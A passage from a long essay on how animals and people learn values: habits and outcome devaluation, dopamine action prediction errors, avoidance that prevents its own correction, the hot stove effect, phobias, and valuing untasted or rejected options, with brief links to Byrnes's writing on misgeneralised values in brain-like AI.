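That requires a circuit for the specific outcome, and animals have evolved one for sodium. Hsu and colleagues describe a group of brainstem neurons that can make mice seek salt even when they have plenty of sodium. Lee, Augustine and colleagues report in *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite* that the taste of sodium quickly reduces the appetite. The system therefore depends closely on detectors in the mouth, which can tell salt from sugar but not sodium from lithium.

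It also requires a learned prediction that reaches the circuit in time. Robinson and Berridge mention elephants in Kenya that reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a cave where they have chewed salty rock. A cue can evidently work from far away, but those elephants may have learned the value of salt by needing it on earlier visits. In the cage with two doors, the rats' innate circuits did not distinguish between actions. When they needed salt, rats whose lever had only ever given access to plain water pressed it as often as the other rats pressed theirs.

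## Habits that continue after the reward has lost its value

Rats short of salt approached the salt lever before they had tasted anything new. A habit, by contrast, persists even after the relevant experience. A rat can eat a food, fall ill, taste the food again and learn to refuse it, yet still press the lever that used to deliver it.

A devaluation test for habits can pair the food with illness several times, so that the rat tastes the food again after it has been ill. Without this second taste, the rat might keep pressing only because its outcome value was out of date. Psychologists call pressing *goal-directed* rather than habitual if it falls after this treatment.

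### Extended training in rats

In 1982, Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed a lever less once the food it delivered had been devalued, while extensively trained rats went on pressing.

It is less clear which aspect of long training matters. Nelson and Killcross (2013), in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, cite Adams's work as evidence that the number of rewards matters more than the number of presses. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a habit forms when the rat no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, and that the amount of training is not decisive in itself. For example, a well-practised rat that always presses at the same rate never finds out whether pressing less would bring less food.

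This would explain why the schedule of rewards matters. If every 20th press delivers a pellet, a rat that presses 10 times a minute gets one pellet every two minutes, and a rat that presses 60 times a minute gets three pellets every minute. If instead a pellet becomes available every 30 seconds on average and the next press delivers it, the slow rat gets about 1.8 pellets a minute and the fast one just under 2, so pressing faster adds very little. Rats trained on the second kind of schedule are less sensitive to devaluation, and Dickinson reported that even limited training favours habits when the connection between pressing and reward is this weak.

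Habits in rats also depend on the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine reported in 2004 that rats with damage there still pressed less for a devalued food after training that made pressing a habit in undamaged rats. Long training was therefore not enough to produce the habit without this region.

### The dispute over habits in people

For years, the main evidence that long training creates habits in people was a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. Thirty-one people learned to press keys for M&Ms or corn chips when they saw certain patterns on a screen. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, people trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days kept pressing. Activity in the posterior putamen, part of the striatum, had increased with practice.

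In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra training. In one experiment, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Two other experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In the first, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training and the one-day group averaged 1,897, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack about equally.

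Two later teams, led by Pool and Gera, also found no effect of extra training on the snack task. However, most of their participants hardly cut back, even after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack, because they could save their winnings for later instead of eating them while full. To rule this out, the researchers had 107 students press keys for gold and diamonds that were worth real money, then announced that gold would now cost them money. Extra training again had no significant effect on how much they cut back. A statistical analysis classed 71 students as clearly adjusting, and most of the other 36 adjusted a little. Clear adjustment was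 more common after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what would happen if extra training strengthened habits.

Students who disliked the devalued reward less also adjusted their behaviour less. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from the two snack experiments. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, however, so lingering desire may not be the whole explanation. Telling people about a loss may also make them think more about what they are doing than a full stomach does.

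A different kind of test gave no better evidence of habits. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which researchers changed the rules so that people earned more by not responding. In the first experiment, participants had practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. Before the change, they made the first response in 90% of the available seconds and the second in 88%. After it, these figures fell to 38% and 36%.

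Practice does matter when people must respond quickly. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people with extra training were more biased towards their old responses about half a second to a second into a trial, but the difference had largely gone by three seconds. Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, found that people were slower to abandon responses they had practised 3.5 times as often as others. The posterior putamen was also more active during training for the more practised responses.

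It is uncertain whether experiments that swap learned responses measure the same thing as devaluation. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), Rafei, Suddell and colleagues trained two groups for six days to give one of two responses to pictures of buildings. One group then had to swap the responses for two of the buildings. They often gave the old response when they had less than half a second to prepare, and these errors fell by 27 percentage points when they had about a second. The other group had to stop responding to buildings that led to a devalued reward. They did so on about 83% of these trials even with the least time to prepare, and more time did not clearly help.

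By the end of the week, the second group's average score on a test of which building led to which reward had dropped from 93% to 79%, and people who scored worse tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued rewards. Some apparent habits may therefore occur because people forget what an action leads to. The evidence up to 2026 shows that well-practised responses can intrude when people are in a hurry, but it does not reliably show that, when people have time to think, practice makes them keep working for something they no longer want.

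### Two accounts of what a habit stores

Researchers also disagree about what practice changes. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) describes one account, in which an animal with a habit acts on a cached value learned from past rewards.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that a habit contains no value at all and that each repetition strengthens it. In simple form, their rule is:

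change in habit strength = α × (action taken − habit strength)

"Action taken" is 1 if the animal performs the action in that situation and 0 if it does something else, and α is again a learning rate. The rule resembles the one for value but has no reward term.

Suppose a rat presses a lever six times and gets a pellet each time. The first three pellets are worth 1 each, and the last three are worth 0. Both quantities start at 0, and α is 0.5.

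| Press | Worth of the pellet | Cached value afterwards | Habit strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.438 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.219 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.984 |

Neither the first three presses nor a standard devaluation test can distinguish the two accounts. No pellets arrive during the test, so neither the cached value nor habit strength can reflect the pellet's new worth. The accounts differ once the rat receives the devalued pellets for pressing. The cached value then falls, though slowly if α is small (with α = 0.1, it takes about seven presses to halve), but habit strength keeps rising until something else makes the rat stop pressing.

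Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, favour the second account. They argue that cached-value learning depends entirely on reward, so it cannot explain why habits are independent of outcomes. In their experiments, people who had chosen an option more often during training later showed a stronger habit for it, and the results suggest this can happen without any external reward. But their measures of habit did not agree with one another or with how habitual people said they were in daily life. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) also describes a tendency to repeat actions that does not depend directly on past rewards.

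### Dopamine that signals an unexpected action

If habits grow by repetition, the brain needs a signal for the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it, called an *action prediction error*. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in the tail (the rearmost part) of the striatum in mice.

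The mice started each trial by poking their noses into a central port, where they heard a burst of tones. They then had to go to the port on one side if the tones were mostly low and the port on the other if they were mostly high. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when a reward arrived and dipped when it did not. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine barely responded to the reward. It rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, whether or not a sound had played.

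The dopamine signal shrank as the mice learned the task, whereas a signal that simply accompanied movement should have stayed the same. Changes in the mice's speed and turning angle could not account for the decline. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced more dopamine, as the rule predicts. For example, if a familiar sound has a habit strength of 0.9 for turning left, a left turn gives an error of 0.1, but after an unfamiliar noise with a strength of 0, it gives an error of 1. Neither rewards that were larger or smaller than expected nor changes in how much an action was worth had a significant effect on the signal.

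The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as the mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulated one, although the stimulation did not change their choice on the same trial. Stimulation at the time of reward had no such effect, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received stimulation. The dopamine therefore seemed to teach the mice to repeat an action without itself being rewarding. Consistent with this, mice were more likely to repeat a choice after a larger natural release of dopamine.

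An animal cannot learn what is worth doing from action prediction errors alone. A simulated learner that had only these errors never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and kept repeating its random choices. A learner with reward prediction errors did learn, and one with both kinds learned faster. Consistent with this, mice without the tail of the striatum, or without the dopamine neurons that supply it, learned more slowly and never performed as well. Silencing cells in the tail had no significant effect on choices early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

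The link to devaluation comes from models of habit, which predict that associations learned this way will not adjust to an outcome's new value. How far the finding extends is also uncertain. Greenstreet and colleagues did find dopamine responses to reward in the posterior dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail. They think movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum may also signal action prediction errors, but they have not shown this. The tail itself responds to threats such as puffs of air, possibly through a separate group of dopamine neurons.

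### A teaching signal outside the protection of reward

The results from the tail of the striatum suggest that fixing the reward signal protects only part of the training signal. Dopamine trains one part of the striatum with an error that includes r and another part with an error that does not, so fixing r does not fix the second error. Costa and colleagues also recorded bursts of dopamine when rats met neutral cues, another sign that some of the brain's teaching signals do not depend on reward.

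Reward still influences habits indirectly, because it helps determine which actions an animal repeats. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that a habit can therefore preserve an action's long-term value even though reward never trained the habit directly. This is useful when rewards fluctuate briefly, since the animal does not abandon an action that usually works.

The same process can preserve a mistake. Suppose something other than reward inflates the value of turning left, and a mouse turns left 200 times as a result. Reward may then bring the value back to its correct level, but the habit is already close to full strength. It weakens only when the mouse hears the same sound and does something other than turn left. Although the reward signal was accurate throughout, it could directly correct only the value, not the habit.

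### When the devalued reward returns

A habit can last a long time if nothing contradicts it. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the tail of the caudate, the equivalent region in primates, where links between stimuli and actions lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. But those animals were not repeatedly receiving something they had come to dislike.

Nelson and Killcross tested rats in that situation. They gave some of the rats daily amphetamine injections for a week before training, which makes habits form unusually early. The rats then learned to press a lever for a sweet drink, and the researchers paired the drink with illness on three days. In a ten-minute test, pressing the lever produced no drink. In a 15-minute test a day later, pressing delivered the drink again, at most about once every 30 seconds.

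One group kept pressing in both tests. These rats had received amphetamine before training, and during training they received eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. Nelson and Killcross call this behavior compulsive because it continued even when pressing produced the drink again, which implies that an ordinary habit would have stopped. If so, an ordinary habit lasts for no more than about 30 deliveries of an unwanted reward. But that estimate comes from rats trained for only a few days, and a habit built over months might last longer.

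Such a quick end would be consistent with a habit driven by a cached value. A habit without value could also end this quickly, but only if the unpleasant drink led some other part of the brain to take control.

The rats that kept pressing the lever had learned that the drink was bad. They showed an aversion to it in a later test with free access. In both tests, they also went less often to the cup where the drink arrived, even though they kept pressing the lever that delivered it.

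## Avoidance that prevents its own correction

The rats that kept pressing for a drink they disliked still received the drink, so they got evidence against pressing. Avoidance can keep an animal from getting such evidence. If an animal expects a shock and always leaves in time, it never finds out that the shocks have stopped, however accurate its innate response to pain.

### Dogs that kept jumping

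Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953), in *Traumatic avoidance learning*, put dogs in a box with a barrier across the middle. A signal came ten seconds before a strong electric shock through the floor, and a dog that jumped the barrier in time avoided the shock. Many dogs avoid the shock consistently after only 5 to 15 training trials, according to *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964).

The researchers then switched off the shock. During 200 more trials, ten a day, the dogs kept jumping, on average faster than before. One dog jumped on about 650 trials in a row.

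Suppose a dog values staying after the warning at −1, and jumping at −0.05 because of the effort. Once the shock is turned off, staying is actually worth 0. If the dog stayed, the error would be 0 − (−1) = +1, and its estimate of the value of staying would start to rise. But the dog jumps because −0.05 is better than −1, so the error never occurs.

To make the dogs stay, the researchers blocked the way with glass. Wyrwicka (1980), in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*, recounts that the dogs stopped trying to jump while the glass was there but jumped again without it. The researchers also tried shocking the dogs on the far side of the barrier, and many jumped into the shock faster than before. Solomon describes this as a general pattern in which punishing an avoidance response with the kind of shock that established it strengthens it at first. Combining the glass with the shock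 on the far side finally stopped most of the dogs from jumping.

### What keeps the jumping going

*Safety out of control* describes a puzzle that troubled early learning theorists. The absence of a shock is ordinary, so it was unclear how it could reward anything. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed that the warning comes to cause fear and that relief from this fear rewards the jump.

A temporal-difference model can express this idea if it stores the strength of each action separately from the value of each situation. After training, the warning has a value of −1 and the far side a value of 0. When the dog jumps, the error is 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1. This error strengthens jumping and, with α = 0.5, raises the warning's value to −0.5. The next jump gives an error of +0.5, and the one after that +0.25. Once the warning's value is back to 0, the errors stop and the dog is no longer afraid,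 but nothing has weakened its tendency to jump.

*Avoidance learning* describes another result from Solomon's laboratory that fits this. Dogs heard the warning buzzer repeatedly without shock, which usually reduces fear, but they still jumped when it sounded. However, fear does not always fade as the model predicts. Wyrwicka cites recordings in which animals' heart rates rose at each warning and returned to normal as soon as they made the avoidance response and the warning stopped.

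She also describes a simpler way to end avoidance, from an experiment by Fonberg. The warning continued however often a dog responded, and stopped only when the dog had not responded for ten seconds. The dogs stopped responding within four sessions, or 46 trials. Neither this experiment nor Solomon's 200 trials involved shock, so the difference was that responding no longer switched off the warning. A learned value had been rewarding avoidance, and the innate response to shock had played no part since training.

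Avoidance does not always last so long. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that kept avoiding for many trials without shock, but after 270 trials were staying past the time when the shock used to come. In a newer task, a tone warns rats of a shock, which they can escape by stepping onto a platform out of reach of the bar that gives them food. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) reports that these rats lost their fear of the tone about as well as rats that got the same shocks but couldn't control them. Avoidance fell after a single session without shock. Rats in this task lose access to food whenever they step onto the platform, whereas Solomon's dogs lost very little by jumping.

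Other rats in the same kind of task were more persistent. In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, researchers removed the platform and played the tone without shock until every rat had largely resumed pressing for food, which took three to five days. When they put the platform back, some rats returned to it when they heard the tone. More training makes the problem worse. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats that had practised avoidance for 20 days still froze more than rats that had practised for eight, after four days of hearing the tone without shock while the platform was blocked.

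### When learned values become correct

Mathematicians and computer scientists worked out in the late 1980s and early 1990s when temporal-difference learning is certain to reach the true values. For a learner that stores a separate value for each of a finite number of situations, these conditions are enough:

- The rewards, and the chances of moving from one situation to another, depend only on the current situation and don't change over time.
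- Rewards are limited in size, and either γ is below 1 or every run comes to an end.
- The learner keeps returning to every situation, without limit.
- The learning rate for each situation shrinks at a suitable pace. Added up over all visits, the rates must come to infinity, but their squares must not. The series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both requirements.

The last condition lets the learner recover from any starting error while the effect of random variation shrinks toward zero. With a fixed α, the estimates end up fluctuating around the true values instead of settling on them.

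The "true values" here are the values under the learner's current behavior. A dog that always jumps can correctly value the warning at 0, because no shock follows when it jumps. To find out which action is best, a learner must also keep trying every action in every situation. Solomon's dogs met the warning ten times a day but did not try staying put.

Suppose an option has a steady average reward, and the animal's estimate of it starts out wrong by E. With a fixed learning rate α, the estimate is on average still wrong by E × (1 − α)ⁿ after n tries. The reward signal sets the value the estimate moves toward, but the estimate changes only when the animal tries the option. Because the animal uses its estimates to choose what to try, a low enough estimate can keep n at 0 and leave the whole error in place.

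### The hot stove effect

This can happen without pain. Suppose a risky option gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, an average of 1, and a safe option always gives 0.8. A learner correctly values the options at 1 and 0.8, uses α = 0.5, and always takes the option with the higher estimate.

The learner tries the risky option first. Half the time it gets 0, its estimate drops to 0.5, and it switches to the safe option for good. Otherwise it gets 2 and its estimate rises to 1.5. A 0 on the second try then lowers the estimate to 0.75, which is also below 0.8. So half of all such learners abandon the better option after one try, and three quarters do so within two. The rest eventually abandon it too, because their estimate never reaches 2, so two 0s in a row always bring it below 0.5.

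With a smaller α, the learner still abandons the risky option, only later. A learner that takes a plain average of all its past rewards has some chance of staying with the risky option forever, but half of such learners still get 0 on the first try and leave.

Now suppose the learner values another option at 3 when its actual reward is 0.5. The estimate falls to 1.75, 1.125, 0.8125 and then 0.656, so the learner drops the option after four tries. Each try earned 0.3 less than the safe option would have, for a total loss of 1.2. A learner that has wrongly given up the risky option loses only 0.2 per choice on average, but it reaches the same total after six choices and keeps losing.

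Denrell and March (2001) named this pattern in *Adaptation as Information Restriction: The Hot Stove Effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one. Their evidence was from simulations, in which learners came to prefer an option with a sure payoff to a risky one that was just as good on average.

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) found a similar asymmetry in people, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*. Participants played a computer game with 36 beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. They gained 10 points for eating a good bean and lost 10 for eating a bad one, but saw a bean's value only if they ate it. They learned to recognize the bad beans better than the good ones. Players who mistook a bad bean for a good one discovered the mistake by eating it, but if they mistook a good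 bean for a bad one, they avoided it and didn't find out. When the game showed every bean's value, eaten or not, the difference largely disappeared.

People can also stop sampling because they have classified things too coarsely. In *The Limits of Learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) had people decide whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees, which were dangerous only if they had a certain combination of two features. Suppose the dangerous bees are the quarter with both stripes and long wings, and that approaching a safe bee earns 1 point while approaching a dangerous one loses 3. Half of the striped bees are then dangerous, so approaching a striped bee earns −1 on average. A person who notices only the stripes will sensibly avoid all striped bees, and so never learn that wings matter. This person earns 0.5 per bee, instead of the 0.75 they would earn by avoiding only the dangerous ones.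 Many participants settled on a one-feature rule, and several changes that the researchers expected to help did not prevent it.

Giving up on an option can still be the right decision, because learning more about it means risking a worse outcome. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a learner that weighs this risk perfectly against the value of learning more has some chance of settling permanently on the worse of two options. Occasional random choices would give it another chance to discover the mistake. They do little harm when the risk is a bad bean, but they would be a poor policy for an animal deciding whether a snake is dangerous.

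### Fears that confirm themselves

People with a phobia, an intense fear of something fairly harmless, avoid what they fear, so they rarely get evidence against the fear. But some people with a spider phobia see spiders often and remain just as frightened. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a learned prediction of fear can itself trigger the innate fear reaction. If the idea of a spider sets off strong arousal, the brain receives no signal that garden spiders don't warrant it. He links this to what the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls a "trapped prior", a belief strong enough to shape the experience that should test it.

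Suppose spiders cause no unpleasant reaction of their own, but the prediction V produces a reaction of k × V. The error is then kV − V. If V = −1 and k = 0.9, the reaction is −0.9 and the error is only +0.1. With α = 0.1, each encounter removes 1% of the remaining fear, so halving it takes about 69 encounters. If k were 0, it would take about seven. If k were 1, the fear would never change, because every encounter would be exactly as bad as predicted.

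The innate circuit may be working normally throughout. But one of its inputs is a learned prediction, so a learned mistake can distort its output even when the circuit itself is protected from change.

Exposure treatment is meant to break both loops. The patient approaches the feared thing in small steps and stays until the fear subsides. In 1991, Öst, Salkovskis and Hellström randomly assigned 34 people with spider phobia to either a single session of up to three hours with a therapist or two weeks of exposure on their own with a manual. Of those who saw a therapist, 71% showed clinically significant improvement, compared with 6% of those who used the manual. One likely reason is that people working alone leave when the fear peaks, which is when leaving brings the most relief. A long session may also work because the body can't keep up a strong reaction for hours, so the experience is milder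 than predicted.

Avoidance can return even after fear has declined. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people learned to cancel an electric shock by clicking a button when a lamp turned a certain colour. The researchers then removed the button and showed the lamp without shocks, and fear declined. When the button came back, people began clicking again. Clicking took little effort, much like carrying anxiety pills everywhere without ever taking them, as some patients do.

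Fear can also return after treatment. A plane crash, for example, can bring back a treated fear of flying. Dunsmoor, Campese and colleagues (2015) argue that the absence of the feared event may not be enough to create a lasting memory of safety. When they replaced the shock with a harmless, unexpected tone, less fear returned later than after ordinary exposure, in both rats and people. If they are right, even an animal that doesn't avoid the situation may not learn enough from the absence of harm.

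### Avoiding experiences that would change one's values

People sometimes avoid an experience because they expect to like it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. His estimate of how rewarding cigarettes would be may be quite accurate, but he wants to prevent that reward from changing his later desires. He also imagines someone leading a long disarmament project who turns down a meditation workshop that would leave them content with the world as it is.

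In the cases of the dogs and the beans, more experience would have brought the learner's values closer to the truth. More experience of smoking would also bring a person's desires closer to the reward signal, but few people would call that a correction. Avoidance can therefore protect a good value or a bad one, and the person avoiding something will usually believe the value is good. People don't resist every such change, though. Byrnes points out that many are glad their desires have changed over the decades and think they are wiser for it.

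This kind of avoidance requires an animal to foresee how an experience would change it. The evidence so far consists of everyday examples, but they are familiar enough to leave little doubt that humans do this.

### How much continued learning can correct

An animal keeps learning throughout its life, so most wrong generalizations ought to correct themselves. This is a good reply to the idea that learned values inevitably go astray, and it holds for most errors that make something look better than it is, because the animal tries the thing and gets less reward than it expected, as the learner did with the option it had valued at 3.

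This kind of correction depends on the animal surviving the attempt. A person who mistakes a death cap for an edible mushroom gets an accurate signal from the stomach hours later, when it may be too late to use it. Correction also requires an event that brings reward or punishment, and there may never be one for a person's view on what the world should be like in 500 years.

After a pessimistic error, something else has to bring the animal back, and need often does. Solomon notes that punishing an animal for working for food tends to have only a temporary effect when it has no other way to eat, because it must take a chance or go hungry. The animal can also discover its error when a warning fails to switch off, a refuge disappears, or another animal shows that the place is safe.

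But even extreme need doesn't always overcome avoidance. Solomon describes preliminary observations of laboratory puppies that had been swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When horsemeat was the only food available, they starved to death beside it. Cats that had received a few shocks while eating sometimes starved themselves too. The animals' hunger was presumably as strong as any innate signal gets, and they would have learned that the food was now safe if they had eaten a mouthful.

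## Valuing a food that nobody has tasted

An animal that wrongly avoids a food has a value for it, learned from an earlier meal or punishment. For a food it has never eaten, the animal has no cached value and no outcome value from which to infer one, and its innate circuits have never responded to the taste. Yet animals and people regularly make non-random choices among new foods, so their brains must get a first estimate of a new food's value from another source.

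### Tea jelly and onion mints

In 2013, researchers at University College London and the University of Oxford combined familiar foods into 13 new ones, including tea jelly, beetroot custard, onion mints and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Nineteen people saw the new foods but could not taste or smell them, then chose between pairs in a brain scanner. Afterwards, the researchers used an auction to measure the value of the foods. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe nearest the midline, had tracked the value of the food each person chose.

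The experiment tested where these values came from by using the fact that brain cells respond less to something they have just responded to. If people imagine tea jelly by activating their cells for tea, those cells should respond less when the person has just been thinking of tea. Participants tasted four ordinary foods and learned abstract shapes that stood for these foods and two of the combinations. In the scanner, they saw the shapes one at a time and vividly imagined each food. Early in the session, the response to tea jelly in the medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus was weaker after tea than after an unrelated food such as avocado. These regions apparently represent an untasted food by bringing back memories of its parts.

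The ingredients also became linked to each other. Thinking of tea now weakened the medial prefrontal response to jelly, although only the imagined dessert connected them. This link was stronger in people who valued the new combinations more (r = 0.47), but it was unrelated to how much they valued the ingredients.

Another 19 people tasted each of the 13 foods once before the experiment. Tea had less effect on their response to tea jelly, and they showed no link between tea and jelly. The reduction was clear in the hippocampus but only marginal in the medial prefrontal cortex (p = 0.053). A single mouthful seems to have given them a memory of the whole food, so they no longer had to assemble it from its ingredients. The effect also shrank during the session in people who had never tasted the foods. Repeatedly imagining a food may therefore have some of the same effect as eating it, and the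 researchers suggest that imagined values can train the brain in place of direct experience.

The groups were small, and scientists still disagree about why repeated activity weakens the scanner signal. The experiment also shows which memories the brain uses but not how it combines their values. Averaging would often fail. If onions and mints are each worth 0.6, their average is also 0.6, but onion mints might be worth −0.5. The average values given by people who had tasted the combinations did not differ significantly from those given by people who had only imagined them. The guesses were therefore probably not very wrong, though a moderate error could go undetected in groups this small.

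### Learning from imagined events

Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, tested more directly whether imagination can train values. Forty-nine participants listed acquaintances, and the researchers picked some whom the participants neither liked nor disliked. On each trial, a participant chose one of two acquaintances, read a short scenario about them and imagined it happening. For some acquaintances, the scenario was pleasant 80% of the time, such as the acquaintance wishing the participant a happy birthday. For others, it was pleasant only 30% of the time, and the rest of the time the acquaintance might, for example, return the participant's bicycle broken.

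People came to choose the first kind of acquaintance more often and liked those acquaintances more afterwards. A simple error-correcting model that used their rating of each imagined scene as the reward predicted their choices best. The prediction errors the model calculated also matched activity in the ventral striatum, as prediction errors about real rewards do.

Suppose a person values Sally at 0.5 and imagines a scene with her that is worth 0.9. The error is 0.4, and with α = 0.5 Sally's value rises to 0.7, although she has done nothing. This improves the estimate only if the imagined scene resembles what Sally would really do. In the experiment, the researchers chose which acquaintances would appear in the pleasant scenes, so there was no reason to expect the scenes to match how those people would really behave. The researchers did not test whether meeting the real person would reverse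 the change.

### Options that people rejected

People can also come to value a rejected option differently without ever finding out what it was like. In the main experiment of *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* (Biderman and Shohamy, 2021), 235 people played art dealers. They saw a series of paintings in pairs, chose one from each pair to sell at auction, and wrote down their reasons. After making all their choices, they learned which of the chosen paintings had made money, but heard nothing about the others. They then chose again, for a bonus, either between two paintings they had picked earlier or between two they had rejected.

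In 92% of choices between paintings they had picked earlier, people preferred the one that had made money. In choices between rejected paintings, only 43% of their preferences were for the one they had passed over for a money-maker, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. A rejected painting therefore looked better if the painting chosen over it had failed. When asked directly, people guessed that 54% of the paintings they had passed over for a failure had made money, compared with 39% of those they had passed over for a success. The pattern recurred in four more experiments, bringing the total to 612 people.

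The instructions did not imply that if one painting failed, its rival had succeeded. Only 22 of the 235 people said they had assumed this, and the effect remained when they were excluded. The effect was stronger in people who remembered the pairs better. Biderman and Shohamy propose that comparing two options links them in memory, so that later learning how one turned out shifts the value of the other in the opposite direction. In sensory preconditioning, by contrast, a cue becomes more attractive when its partner is followed by food. But the evidence about memory is only a correlation, and some people valued a painting more when its rival succeeded.

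A diner who orders the soup and finds it dull may decide that the fish would have been better. The reward signal from the soup was accurate, but the diner has raised the value of the fish without tasting it, and that value won't be corrected until the diner orders the fish. The diner may even have changed it in the wrong direction, since dull soup is some evidence of a bad kitchen, which would make the fish worse too. If the soup is excellent, the diner may think less of the fish and have even less reason to try it.

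### Two rules that fit every meal

All of these guesses extend past experience to a new case, and there is usually more than one way to do that. In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised January 2026), the tenth post of his series, Byrnes argues that many sets of learned values can fit the same history of reward but differ on anything new. He is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, but the argument applies equally to the brain. One of his examples is punishment for lying, which is hard to tell apart from punishment for getting caught. A child whose parents scold every lie they detect could learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad, and only the first lesson counts against a lie that nobody will discover.

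Byrnes thinks the problem grows with intelligence, because an intelligent mind keeps having ideas unlike any it has had before and can evaluate them only by matching parts of each one to old ideas.

Suppose a young rat has eaten only sweet foods with familiar flavours, perhaps known from its mother's milk, and that every meal gave a reward of 1. If the rat predicts reward by adding a weight for sweetness to a weight for familiarity, as in the example of the light and the buzzer, any two weights that sum to 1 predict the reward of every meal perfectly.

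| Rule | Weight for sweet | Weight for familiar | Value of a sweet, familiar food | Value of a sweet, unfamiliar food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet is good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Familiar is good | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each counts for half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sweet is good, familiar is bad | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the effort of eating subtracts 0.3 from the reward, a rat that has learned "sweet is good" expects a net gain of 0.7 from a sweet, unfamiliar food and eats it. A rat that has learned "familiar is good" expects a net loss of 0.3 and leaves it.

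Which rule a rat learns depends on its starting weights. Both features are present at every meal, so each meal changes both weights equally and the gap between them stays constant. With α = 0.5, a rat that starts with weights of 0.6 for sweet and 0 for familiar has an error of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 at its first meal, which raises the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. They now add up to 1, so learning stops. The rat expects to gain 0.5 from the new food, so it eats it. A rat with these starting weights reversed ends up with 0.2 for sweet and 0.8 for familiar. It expects to lose 0.1 and doesn't eat the new food, although both rats have had the same meals and rewards.

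Eating a different kind of meal, such as an unfamiliar sweet food, is the only way to begin to tell the rules apart, but the second rat won't try one.

Both rules are partly right for real rodents. In *Memory-dependent effects on palatability in mice*, Austen, Strickland and Sanderson (2016) gave 16 mice sugar water with one flavour, cherry or grape, for eight days, then offered them both flavours, equally sweetened. Mice lick in quick bursts, which get longer as a drink gets sweeter. In the first five minutes, the mice licked in longer bursts for the familiar flavour, as though it were sweeter. The difference disappeared in the next five minutes, perhaps because the new flavour was becoming familiar, though the mice were also licking less by then.

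Austen and colleagues suggest that mice are innately wary of new flavours, and that remembering a flavour reduces this wariness. If so, the reward from a drink depends partly on whether the mouse remembers its flavour. The rule that produces the reward can still be fixed, but memory is one of its inputs.

### Blaming the new flavour

After an animal tries a new food, it has to work out which of the things it ate caused how it feels. This is difficult when an illness starts long after the meal. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice a sweet grape drink and, 30 minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride to make them ill. In tests that began two days later, mice that had first tasted the drink on the day of the injection strongly avoided it, while mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still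 preferred it to water.

In the central amygdala, 34% of recorded neurons became more active when mice drank a new flavour, compared with 17% for a familiar one. The neurons fell quiet after the drink rather than staying active until the illness came. When the mice became ill, CGRP neurons, which are hindbrain cells that signal sickness to the amygdala, selectively reactivated the neurons that had responded to the new flavour. The neurons that were reactivated most also responded more strongly when the mice tasted the drink again.

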